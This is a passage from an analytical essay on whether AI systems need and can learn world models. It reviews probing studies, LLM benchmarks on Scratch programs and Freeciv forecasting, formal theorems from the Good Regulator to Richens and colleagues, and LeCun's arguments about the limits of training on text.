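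They then applied the probe, using tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. They also trained it directly to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, but its predictions were poor.

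Finally, they trained it to predict the strength of the force on a larger collection of systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits some numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible. Because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the fit is poor, the odd formulas are good evidence that the network did not use Newton's law, but weak evidence that it used five other laws instead.

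*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens rather than as a number, and training started with no indication that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. The trained network represented a circular orbit as four blurred clouds. A network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance if it doesn't represent how far apart two points are.

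Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain numbers, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to correct small errors. The networks learned different things depending on how many past positions they could use. With the last 100 positions available, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

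This problem was easier because every sun had the same mass, and Liu and colleagues used ordinary probes rather than the inductive bias probe. But their result shows that a network can fail a test for Newton's model because it has learned Kepler's. An ellipse is a compact and accurate description of an orbit, not a collection of shortcuts. In these experiments, the networks with the longer memory also predicted orbits better. But the ellipse would not help a network answer a question about forces or predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine.

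### What these studies found about large language models

The taxi, Othello and orbit networks were small, and each learned only one thing. Their results are therefore weak evidence that chatbots, which learn from a large part of everything people have written, also lack world models. Both papers by Vafa and his colleagues include a short, limited test of large language models.

In the 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated further statements consistently only 21% of the time. The most consistent of the eight models did so 53% of the time. All of these models are more than two years old.

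In the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested whether o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google could predict the forces on orbiting planets. They could not retrain these models, so they put the data into the prompt. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the rest. The prompt described the planet and the sun but labelled the forces only as "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law for any of the three models.

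The right answer takes little calculation. The masses within one system stay the same, so the force times the squared distance is constant. In the prompt that the paper prints, the first known force gives a constant of about 0.0212, so the force at the last position is 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. All three models were certainly trained on text about Newton's law, so they failed to recognise that it applied. That is a real weakness for doing science, but a test with five solar systems and an unlabelled column of numbers can't show whether the models have a usable model of gravity. A prompt that named the quantity might have produced quite different results.

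### Predicting what a program will do

More recent tests use large language models from the start and focus on the effects of actions. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses projects written in Scratch, a programming language in which children build games from coloured blocks. Running a project gives the exact result of any action, including changes to variables that never appear on screen.

Most of a program's state stays the same from one moment to the next, which makes the usual way of scoring predictions misleading. In one of Lin and Zhang's examples, the player of a fruit-catching game presses the right arrow, and six of the 496 recorded facts about the game change. A predictor that copies the old state gets about 98.8% of them right. So does a predictor that has learned "the arrow adds 40" and moves the basket from 208 to 248, although the edge of the stage stops it at 240. Lin and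 Zhang therefore give credit only for naming a fact that changes and giving its correct new value, so copying scores zero. Their score combines the share of predicted changes that are right with the share of real changes that the model predicted.

Lin and Zhang tested seven models on small programs written for the test. When the models saw only the current state and the action, Claude Opus 5 scored highest with 30.0%, followed by Kimi K3 with 27.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 14.0%, and two models scored zero. On projects by real Scratch users, all seven scored zero. A single state doesn't show that catching an apple adds a point in a particular game, so these figures partly measure how well a model guesses a programmer's habits.

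All the models improved when they were shown the whole program, scoring between 41.9% and 55.4%, with GPT-5.6 Sol now in the lead. This result is more telling because the models had all the information they needed and still missed many of the consequences. The scores rest on only 17 cases, though, and Lin and Zhang report no human baseline. The models also could not run the code. A model with access to the Scratch software could get every answer right by executing the project, as programmers normally do, so the benchmark measures unaided simulation more than what an agent with tools could achieve.

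Separate cases with longer sequences of actions show where errors build up. As the sequences grew from 2 to 20 actions, average accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points for the full state and by 14.2 for hidden facts such as variables, a decline that an overall score would have mostly concealed.

### Forecasts and interventions in a strategy game

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source game in which civilisations expand, trade, form alliances and fight over hundreds of turns. The game's own programs play all the civilisations. A language model reads reports on the game so far and answers three kinds of question. It forecasts quantities and events, such as a civilisation's population or the capture of a city. It infers hidden facts, such as how aggressive each civilisation is. It also predicts what would happen if someone edited the game, for instance by destroying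 several cities. The researchers continue a saved game with and without the edit to find its true effect.

The paper tested eleven models on 475 game worlds, with a smaller sample for the two most expensive models. On its overall scale, 0 roughly corresponds to simple reference forecasts and 100 to a forecaster who knows the game's rules and complete present state, but not its future dice rolls. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 29.5, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 27.7. This paper has no human baseline either. Its "expert", which scored 51.2, is GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and software tools. The same model scored much lower without them, so a good part of what it lacked was knowledge of this game and the means to calculate.

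Skill at forecasting did not carry over to the other questions. GLM-5.3 forecast quantities best of the eleven, and as well as the expert system, but it ranked the civilisations' hidden traits no better than chance. It seems to have extended trends well without identifying what drove them.

Predicting the size of an intervention's effect was harder still. The researchers add up the errors in the predicted effects, divide by the total size of the real effects and subtract the result from 1. If an edit lowers the population by 10 and a model predicts a fall of 25, the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. Predicting no effect would score 0, and all eleven models scored below that in the main setting. Most got the direction right more often than not. Their main error was predicting changes that were too large, and they shifted their forecasts about as much after trivial edits as after serious ones.

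Because the researchers have a record of every turn, they can also check a model's intermediate steps. They had some models predict intermediate states before giving a final answer. In 4.7% to 9.5% of cases, a model beat the reference forecast on the final answer but not on the intermediate states. Anyone who scored only final answers would have attributed those cases to a good model of the game.

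### Letting the system explore first

In the orbit experiment and in Freeciv, the researchers chose what the system would see, whereas Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, let the system explore for itself. One co-author, Josh Tenenbaum, argues that the industry's approach lacks the capacity to build models.

The WorldTest protocol has two phases. The agent first explores an unfamiliar environment for as long as it likes, with no reward or goal, and can reset it at any time. It must then act in a changed version of the environment, or pursue a goal there that it did not know about while exploring. The agent can't prepare by practising one task, and the examiners don't have to inspect its internal activity or prescribe the form of its model.

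The researchers built 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of growing plants, and set three tasks in each. In the first, the agent watches a partly covered sequence and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options. In the second, a rule changes partway through and the agent has to report when. In the third, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

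Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five language models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a Qwen3 model. People outperformed the models in every environment and on every type of task. The researchers describe the human scores as close to the best possible, while the models often failed.

The human baseline is generous, however. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their results as the "human" score because many online participants make little effort. On a task scored as right or wrong, humans therefore get full marks whenever at least five of the twenty succeed. In the task with six options, twenty people guessing at random would get full marks on nearly a quarter of the problems. Each model had a single attempt. The ranking may well stay the same under a fairer comparison, but the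 size of the gap is uncertain, and the models are well over a year old.

The records of how people and models explored are more informative than the ranking. About an eighth of people's different actions were resets and another eighth were waiting, and after a reset people tended to repeat what they had done before, as one would to test a guess. For every model, resets and waiting together made up less than 7%, and Claude never reset the environment in 31 of the 43 worlds. Some models also detected that new observations contradicted the rules they had inferred, but still answered according to the old rules. Sutton's maze programs had also explored too little, which is why they missed a new shortcut.

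### What behavioural tests can't settle

All of these tests compare a system with a world model that the tester supplies, such as a street map, Newton's law or the code of a game. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the inductive bias probe. A low score shows that the system does not generalise according to that model, but the system may use another model or none. The tester can try other candidates, as Vafa and colleagues did with the sets of legal moves in Othello, but only those that someone has thought of. In much of biology and economics nobody knows the true model, so the method has nothing to compare the system with.

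A system can also fail for reasons other than a bad model. It may have a good model and not apply it, as perhaps happened when chatbots received forces without a label. It may make mistakes in a long calculation, as with the Scratch programs, or never collect the observations it needed, as in the grid worlds. Similarly, a person who knows a town well can still give a visitor wrong directions. Repeating a test with more help, as Lin and Zhang did by showing the program, narrows down the cause. An engineer choosing a system to run a warehouse has little use for a good model that the system doesn't apply, but a researcher who wants to know whether training on text can produce a good model has to distinguish lacking one from not applying it.

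Success is also ambiguous, because a test excludes only the shortcuts its designer anticipated. The next-move test's designers did not anticipate a predictor that ignores the board, and a better test may have gaps that nobody has found yet. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (Shindo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that predicting the results of newly chosen actions is a stricter test than explaining recorded results, because a system can't fit its explanation to the outcome afterwards.

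Even very strict behavioural tests cannot fully separate a world model from a collection of shortcuts. The lookup table for noughts and crosses would score perfectly on compression and distinction in its own game, and nobody could tell it from a program that keeps track of the board by its answers alone. To distinguish them, one has to examine their internal workings or change the game so that the stored answers no longer apply.

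## The premise that a general agent must have a world model

Rodney Brooks denied that intelligence needs an internal representation of the world, and built robots to support his view. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots made of independent parts that run in parallel, each connected directly to the world through its own sensing and acting. No central planner receives a description of the scene. The robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

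A robot of this kind in the four-room flat might have one part that stops it before it hits a wall, another that follows the wall on its left, and a third that pushes any door in its way. It would eventually reach the charger without a map or any estimate of how often the door sticks. This is a good counterexample to the claim that all useful behaviour requires a model, but it doesn't refute the necessity premise, which is about generally capable agents rather than robots that wander around an office.

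Followers of Brooks can now point to more versatile systems. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) mention several robot controllers and other agents that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit predictor, but argue that any such agent must still have learned a model if it is sufficiently capable. Their paper is one of a series of attempts since 1970 to prove that good behaviour implies a model.

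### The Good Regulator Theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby titled their 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists still cite it as proof that brains or robots need internal models, but it proves much less than that.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* sets out the argument with three variables. S is the state of the system, such as the weather. R is what the regulator does, such as turning on the heating. Z is the outcome, such as the temperature of a room, and depends only on S and R. A regulator counts as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

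H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z)

and if it does not act more randomly than it needs to.

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability. A heating and cooling system keeps the room at 20°C in mild and hot weather. In cold weather it tosses a coin, and either heats the room to 20°C or does nothing and lets it fall to 12°C. The room is then at 20°C with probability 5/6, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the system always heated the room in cold weather, the entropy would be zero. In general, whenever a random choice leads to different outcomes, the regulator can lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common. If two actions lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random doesn't change the entropy, but Conant and Ashby exclude it as unnecessary complexity. That leaves a regulator whose action depends only on the state of the system, R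 = f(S).

Conant and Ashby call the regulator R a model of the system S only because R is a function of S. A function can be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing whatever state S is in could count as a model. Their definition of "good" is also odd, since a thermostat that reliably kept a living room at 177°C would satisfy it. The proof assumes that the regulator has direct access to S, whereas an ordinary thermostat measures the temperature of the room.

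Thobani adds in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the proof shows only that some of the best regulators are deterministic, not that all are. Thobani illustrates the problem of constant functions with a game of golf. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whenever the putter's angle is between 60 and 120 degrees. The simplest regulator holds the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees. It meets all of the theorem's conditions but contains no information about where the hole is.

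### The Internal Model Principle and the bicycle

Control theorists later proved stronger results, known together as the Internal Model Principle. Thobani examines a general version that W. M. Wonham published in 2018. It concerns a controller that protects some device from disturbances in the outside world, and it makes four assumptions:

- The state of the outside world determines the states of the controller and the device.
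- The controller's states over time are enough to work out the state in which the outside world began.
- The device and controller eventually settle into good states.
- In a good state, the controller receives no error signal, and its next state depends only on its present one.

It follows that every state of the outside world corresponds to a different state of the controller, so the controller's changes mirror the world's. The golf putter fails this test because it never changes.

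Thobani gives the example of a bicycle's suspension and checks that it meets all four assumptions. The bicycle rolls over ground that gradually levels out, with each change in height half the size of the one before. The spring acts as the controller and the frame as the device it protects, and each height of the ground gives the spring a different length. But the spring has that length only because the ground is pressing on it at that moment. Nobody could take the spring off the bicycle and use it to work out how the ground will change next, and nothing on the bicycle uses the spring's length to predict anything.

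One might therefore require the controller to keep mirroring the world after losing contact with it. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock far up the beach, a low one drags it down to the seabed, and no later wave affects it. The rock's location shows whether the first wave was high or low, and radioactive decay inside the rock shows how long ago that wave came. Together these determine the height of every later wave, so the rock formally meets even the stricter requirement.

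In practice, reading the waves from the rock might require an endless list pairing clock readings with wave heights, and whoever wrote the list would already need to know the waves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg address much the same problem in neural networks by requiring the read-out function to be simple. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions an agent can use to guide its behaviour, and calls for a new theorem about when agents need such a model.

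### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, repaired the Good Regulator Theorem by giving the regulator a reason to store information. In his version, the regulator first observes some data, X, and may store only a summary of it, M. It then learns which of many tasks it has to do, and acts using only M and the task.

Wentworth assumes that the regulator acts optimally and that M contains no unnecessary information. He also assumes that the tasks are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system lead to different best actions on at least one task. Under these conditions, M must correspond one-to-one to the belief P(S | X), the probability of each state of the system given the data.

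For example, suppose the robot in the flat tries the bedroom door in the morning, when there may be a lock it can't see. In the evening its owner offers it a choice between a fixed payment q and a prize of 1 if the next push opens the door. After one failed push in the morning, the chance that the next one works is 0.64 × 0.8, or about 0.51. After two failures it is about 0.21. If q is always 0.9, the robot should take the payment in both cases and can forget how many pushes failed. If q is sometimes 0.4, it should then push after one failure but take the payment after two, so its summary must distinguish the two cases.

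This explains why generality might require a model, since an agent that doesn't know its future tasks can't tell what it may safely forget. But the theorem guarantees only that the summary contains as much information as the belief, however it is encoded. A count of failed pushes would be enough, because each count corresponds to exactly one belief. Someone could therefore accept Wentworth's theorem and still deny that the counting robot has a model of the lock.

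### Doorstops and detectives

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a model as something an observer attributes to an agent, not as a property of the agent alone.

The observer starts by choosing which combined states of agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good combined states that the two never leave once they are in it. Call this set K. When the agent is in internal state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that K pairs with x:

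ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in K }

Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed in this way always change consistently. The agent may forget details, but after each action and sensor reading, its new belief still allows for every state that the old belief and the reading leave possible.

For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25°C. The room warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The thermostat turns the heating off at 25 and on at 19. When the heating is on, the observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees, and when it is off, between 20 and 25. If the heating is on and the sensor reads 22, an ideal reasoner would conclude that the room is at 22. The thermostat leaves the heating on, so its attributed belief is still "between 19 and 24", which is vaguer but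 true.

The theorem applies to any good regulator that is deterministic and operates in discrete steps, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so it has one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, but they don't try to separate the trivial parts of a model from the rest. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't recommend that engineers begin by building a model. The theorem gives little support to the premise that a general agent must have a world model, because we can't use it to work out what a general agent needs beyond what a doorstop has.

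### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "world model" in the dynamics sense, so a single belief attributed to a doorstop would not count as a world model.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, whose transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent always sees the full state, and every state is reachable from every other. The flat with the sticking door and no hidden lock meets these conditions, but an environment in which the robot could break beyond repair doesn't, because the robot could never get back to a working state.

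A simple goal is an instruction to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, such as going to the kitchen, turning on the dishwasher at the next step and then returning to the charger. The number of goals in the sequence is its depth, n. The agent can also receive an either-or goal, which it achieves by completing any one of several sequences.

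Richens and colleagues then define competence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent)

where δ is the highest failure rate allowed. If even the best possible agent would succeed only half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 45% of the time. The definition does not mention how the agent works or how anyone trained it.

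Theorem 1 is that the policy of any such agent, with n greater than 1, determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

| P̂ − P | ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof consists of a procedure for extracting these estimates. Suppose an investigator wants to find out how often the bedroom door opens, but can only give the robot goals and watch its first move. The robot starts in the study, and the investigator gives it this either-or goal:

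- go first to the kitchen, then push the bedroom door from the hall ten times in all, and have it open at most k times; or
- go first to the bedroom, then do the same, and have it open more than k times.

The robot may take as long as it likes to get back to the hall between pushes. Its opening move has no effect on the door, but it commits the robot to one of the two alternatives. If the door opens on 80% of pushes, the chances are:

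| k | At most k openings | More than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

As the investigator raises k from 0, a robot that always chooses the better alternative switches from the bedroom to the kitchen at k = 8. Dividing by ten gives an estimate of 0.8. A robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the worse alternative is never close enough to the better one. With δ = 0.6, it could switch anywhere from k = 7 to k = 9, so the estimate could range from 0.7 to 0.9.

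Repeating this for every state, action and possible next state gives the whole transition function. The procedure is the same for every agent and environment that meets the conditions, and the investigator doesn't need to know any of the probabilities beforehand, so the information must come from the agent's choices. This is an advance on the rock example, where the reader had to supply the answers, and it strengthens the idea that a policy implicitly contains a model. An investigator can work out how often a door opens from how a robot would respond to many different goals, but not just from the fact that it pushes the door on 60% of its visits.

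Economists and philosophers have long used theorems, most famously Leonard Savage's, to attribute beliefs to an agent based on its choices. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to fit such beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, so the beliefs are no evidence of what the agent has learned. Their own procedure recovers the environment's true probabilities. If we assume only that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is wrong.

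### How accurate the model has to be

With δ = 0.1, the error bound is:

| True probability | n = 11 | n = 51 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

A goal's depth is two for each attempt at a transition, one for getting into position and one for the result, plus one for the opening move. The three depths therefore correspond to 5, 25 and 500 attempts. For N attempts, the bound is the usual standard error after observing N attempts, √(P(1 − P)/N), divided by √(1 − δ). Testing an agent with goals about 500 pushes therefore measures its knowledge of the door about as precisely as observing 500 pushes would measure the door's actual behavior.

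The error bound can be small even when the failure rate is high. At a depth of 1,001 and a probability of 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.9 has an error of at most 0.07. For any δ below 1, increasing the depth can make the error arbitrarily small.

The bound is less informative for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about twice the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still be competent by this definition. With δ = 0.1, the bound doesn't rule out an estimate of zero until the depth exceeds about 220, or about 2,200 if the probability is 0.001. Richens and colleagues see this as natural, since agents with modest goals need to know only the more common transitions. But a rare event can matter a lot, and success at short tasks would not show that an agent has learned about it.

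### Agents that care only about the next step

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove this as Theorem 2, for agents that act optimally on goals of the form "be in one of these states after the next action". Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach one of those states, but not how likely. Suppose the robot can push the door with its left or its right arm, and both work equally well. Using the left arm every time is optimal whether the door opens on 1% of pushes or on 99%, so the robot's choices put no limit on the probability.

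Brooks's office robots, whose parts responded directly to what was in front of them, may have been closer to this case. If so, the two theorems together suggest why the robots could work without a model and why their success was poor evidence that agents with longer plans could do the same.

### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on artificial agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps.

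| Maximum goal depth | Average error after 500 steps | After 5,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the competence condition and the theorem did not apply. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents that did well on average. This is encouraging for applying the result to real systems, which nearly always fail at something.

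But all of these agents were model-based. Each had estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, and the procedure recovered those estimates without access to the agents' internals. The remaining errors are about as large as one would expect in the agents' own models. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and for a result with a probability of 0.2, the average error after 100 tries is about 0.03. The experiment shows that the extraction works, but model-free agents would have been a better test of the necessity premise.

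### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and always see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

For an agent that randomises, δ must be below one half, because an agent that knew nothing about the door could still achieve at least half of the best possible success rate by tossing a coin between any two alternatives. The bound is also looser, so a randomising agent can know somewhat less than a deterministic one, though it must still know something. With a probability of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 1,001, compared with 0.11 and 0.02 for a deterministic agent.

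Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. An either-or goal about 25 pushes is a list of some 34 million sequences of successes and failures, but Cifuentes needs only two sequences per goal, such as "the door opens r times in a row" or "it fails to open once". Suppose an optimal robot prefers seven openings in a row to one failure, but prefers one failure to eight openings in a row. If p is the chance that the door opens, then p⁷ ≥ 1 − p and p⁸ ≤ 1 − p, which puts p between about 0.797 and 0.812. One could imagine giving a robot these instructions, which makes the competence condition more reasonable.

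The extension to hidden states holds even when all states look the same to the agent, provided that the goals refer to the true states. A blind robot in the flat can't tell when it is in the hall, but Cifuentes argues that it can still carry out a goal about pushing the door from there by wandering at random. Because there is no time limit, it will eventually make the required number of pushes from the hall, and no strategy would give it a better chance of success. It may achieve the goal without knowing it. The only decision that matters is the first move, which depends on the door's true probability.

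The result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. For example, a blind robot whose observations never change can be optimal at goals about those observations without knowing anything about the flat. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

The goals in the original theorem's proof test whether an agent can bet correctly on how often each action has each result. They hardly test whether it can find its way around, since a random walk does that part as well as anything else. An agent that bets well on these frequencies must have information about them, so the conclusion is closer to the assumption than the phrase "general agent" suggests. A defender can fairly reply that a truly general agent ought to handle these goals along with all the others, but must then show that the agents people call general do handle them.

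### New environments and causal models

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that pursues new goals in one unchanging environment. In a related result from 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which specifies what causes what.

According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose the state of the flat includes whether the air in the hall is damp and whether the bedroom door is swollen, and the damp causes the swelling within a single time step. The transition function specifies how often the two occur together, but the same numbers would fit if the swollen door made the air damp. A robot that knows only these numbers can plan perfectly for any goal in the flat as it is. But if the owner buys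 a dehumidifier, the robot can't tell whether the door will open more easily.

Most people in this debate use "general intelligence" to include coping with unfamiliar environments, such as a stranger's flat, as well as new tasks in a familiar one. The 2024 theorem therefore comes closer to supporting the premise, though its condition is harder to meet.

### From the theorem to the premise

In *General agents need world models*, a short summary of their work, Richens, Abel and colleagues list "No model-free path to AGI" as one consequence. If "model-free" describes an agent that has learned nothing about how its environment works, the claim holds for agents that meet the conditions. But in reinforcement learning the term usually describes an agent with no explicit predictor, and such agents remain possible.

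A program could store the right action for every goal and every possible history in a table. An investigator could extract the whole transition function from the program's choices, although it never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The result therefore doesn't meet Thobani's demand for predictions that guide behaviour. Such a table would be far too large for any realistic environment, so an agent with limited memory would probably have to store the probabilities compactly and work out its actions from them. Proving this would require something like the memory limit in Wentworth's theorem, which Theorem 1 lacks.

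The theorem also doesn't require the world model to be a separate module. A set of parallel parts like those in Brooks's robots could together have a policy that encodes every transition probability, even if no single part represented any of them. The theorem does count against the hope that observing the world can replace knowing how it works. The robot in the proof sees the full state at every step, but it has to commit to one alternative before the first push, when observation can't tell it how often the door will open.

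Richens and colleagues think the result favours agents with explicit models, because no general agent can avoid the difficulty of learning one. An engineer could equally conclude that there is no need to build in a model, since any sufficiently competent agent will have acquired the information it would contain anyway.

It is also doubtful whether real agents meet the competence condition. People are generally intelligent by any ordinary standard, but few could say whether their front-door key will need a second try more than 12 of the next 500 times they use it. Someone who guesses badly wrong here may have a δ close to 1, and the bound then guarantees almost nothing. The theorem therefore can't establish that people have world models, or that a machine as general as a person would need one. People may still have them, since, as Richens and colleagues note, an agent can know its environment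 well and plan badly, in which case its choices reveal less than it knows.

The condition also requires the agent to choose well from its first move, before it has had any chance to learn. An agent that could learn any new flat in ten minutes would be general in the usual sense, but it would fail the test on arrival because it would know nothing about the doors. It might pass after ten minutes of trying them.

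## The premise that language models cannot acquire an adequate world model

The language premise is that a language model cannot learn an adequate world model from text. Without this premise, a language model might still become a general agent, even if every general agent needs a world model. In *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun argue that a machine trained on words and sentences alone will never reach a human level of understanding, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe" (quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*). Mitchell also cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly over whether some models trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

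Whether this premise holds depends largely on what "adequate" means, since a model of what commands do inside a computer may be adequate for programming but useless for plumbing.

### What people do not write down

Browning and LeCun first argue that text omits most of what people learn through their bodies. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun says that people don't need to tell each other what they all already know, so most of what babies learn about objects never gets into text. Someone who imagines turning a water bottle by 90 degrees, or plans to build something out of wood, uses a mental model that has little to do with words.

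Fridman replies that text conveys this knowledge indirectly. If he knocked over his cup, LeCun might make a joke about it, from which a reader could learn that cups fall and sometimes break. A network that read a trillion such remarks could piece together a good deal about gravity. LeCun accepts that a reader can learn that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers, but he doubts that a system trained only on text could judge more complicated cases that nobody has described.

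Supporters and critics of the premise are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. People have written a great deal about locked doors, which is enough for a chatbot to advise its owner to call a locksmith. A robot in the four-room flat needs to know how hard to push a particular door that sticks, and people have written almost nothing about that. The argument is therefore strong for physical skills but much weaker for mathematics, law and software, which people have developed largely in writing.

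LeCun also says in the interview that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but he concedes that this reality could be simulated. This concession has become more important since. A language model that learns by running commands on a computer and observing the results has some grounding of this kind, although a computer is a much simpler environment than a kitchen.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

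LeCun's second argument compares amounts of data. He has given several versions of the figures, including one in the 2024 interview. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) reported another in November.

| | 2024 interview | Reported in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 20 to 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | 60 to 90 terabytes |
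| Hours awake by the age of four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Data from the eyes to the brain, per second | 20 megabytes | 2 megabytes |
| Total seen by the age of four | 1,150 terabytes | 115 terabytes |
| Sight divided by text | 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

The multiplication is correct in both versions. In the later one, 16,000 hours is 57.6 million seconds, which at 2 megabytes a second makes 115 terabytes. In the 2024 version, the child has seen about 58 times as much data as the model has read, but in the later version the two amounts are roughly equal. Most of the change comes from the tenfold cut in the estimate for the optic nerve. Even the lower estimate may be too high, since others range from about 1 to 10 megabits per second. At those rates, a four-year-old would have taken in 7 to 72 terabytes, which is about as much as the model's text or considerably less.

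Raw bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. At 2 megabytes a second, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, about as much as the text of 12,000 long novels. Fridman makes a related objection, that language is already highly compressed. These objections don't show that text contains more useful information than sight, because nobody knows how much of either is useful for building a world model.

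A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such comparisons should include blind and deafblind people, as well as the images that today's leading models learn from. People who are blind from birth receive almost no visual data and still become generally intelligent, so general intelligence can't require a large amount of it. LeCun could reasonably answer that they learn about the world by touch, which he says has a similar bandwidth to sight, but that would change the argument from one about seeing to one about having a body.

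Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…*, reports a finding that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published on October 29, 2026. A small AI model trained on good data represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size. This supports the view that good data can matter more than size, but it can't establish the premise, which is about every possible language model.

### Do errors multiply?

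LeCun's third argument is that errors compound. By the formula in his 2024 slides, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per token. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this probability halves about every 70 tokens with an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 with 0.1%. Even at the lower rate, a proof of 10,000 tokens would have about a one in 22,000 chance of being correct.

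Miranda points out that the formula assumes that every token has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that they cannot be corrected. LeCun himself told Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption".

Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the constant error rate. They argue that only 5 to 10% of tokens are real decision points and that the rest nearly write themselves. With k key tokens, their formula is

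P(correct) = (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

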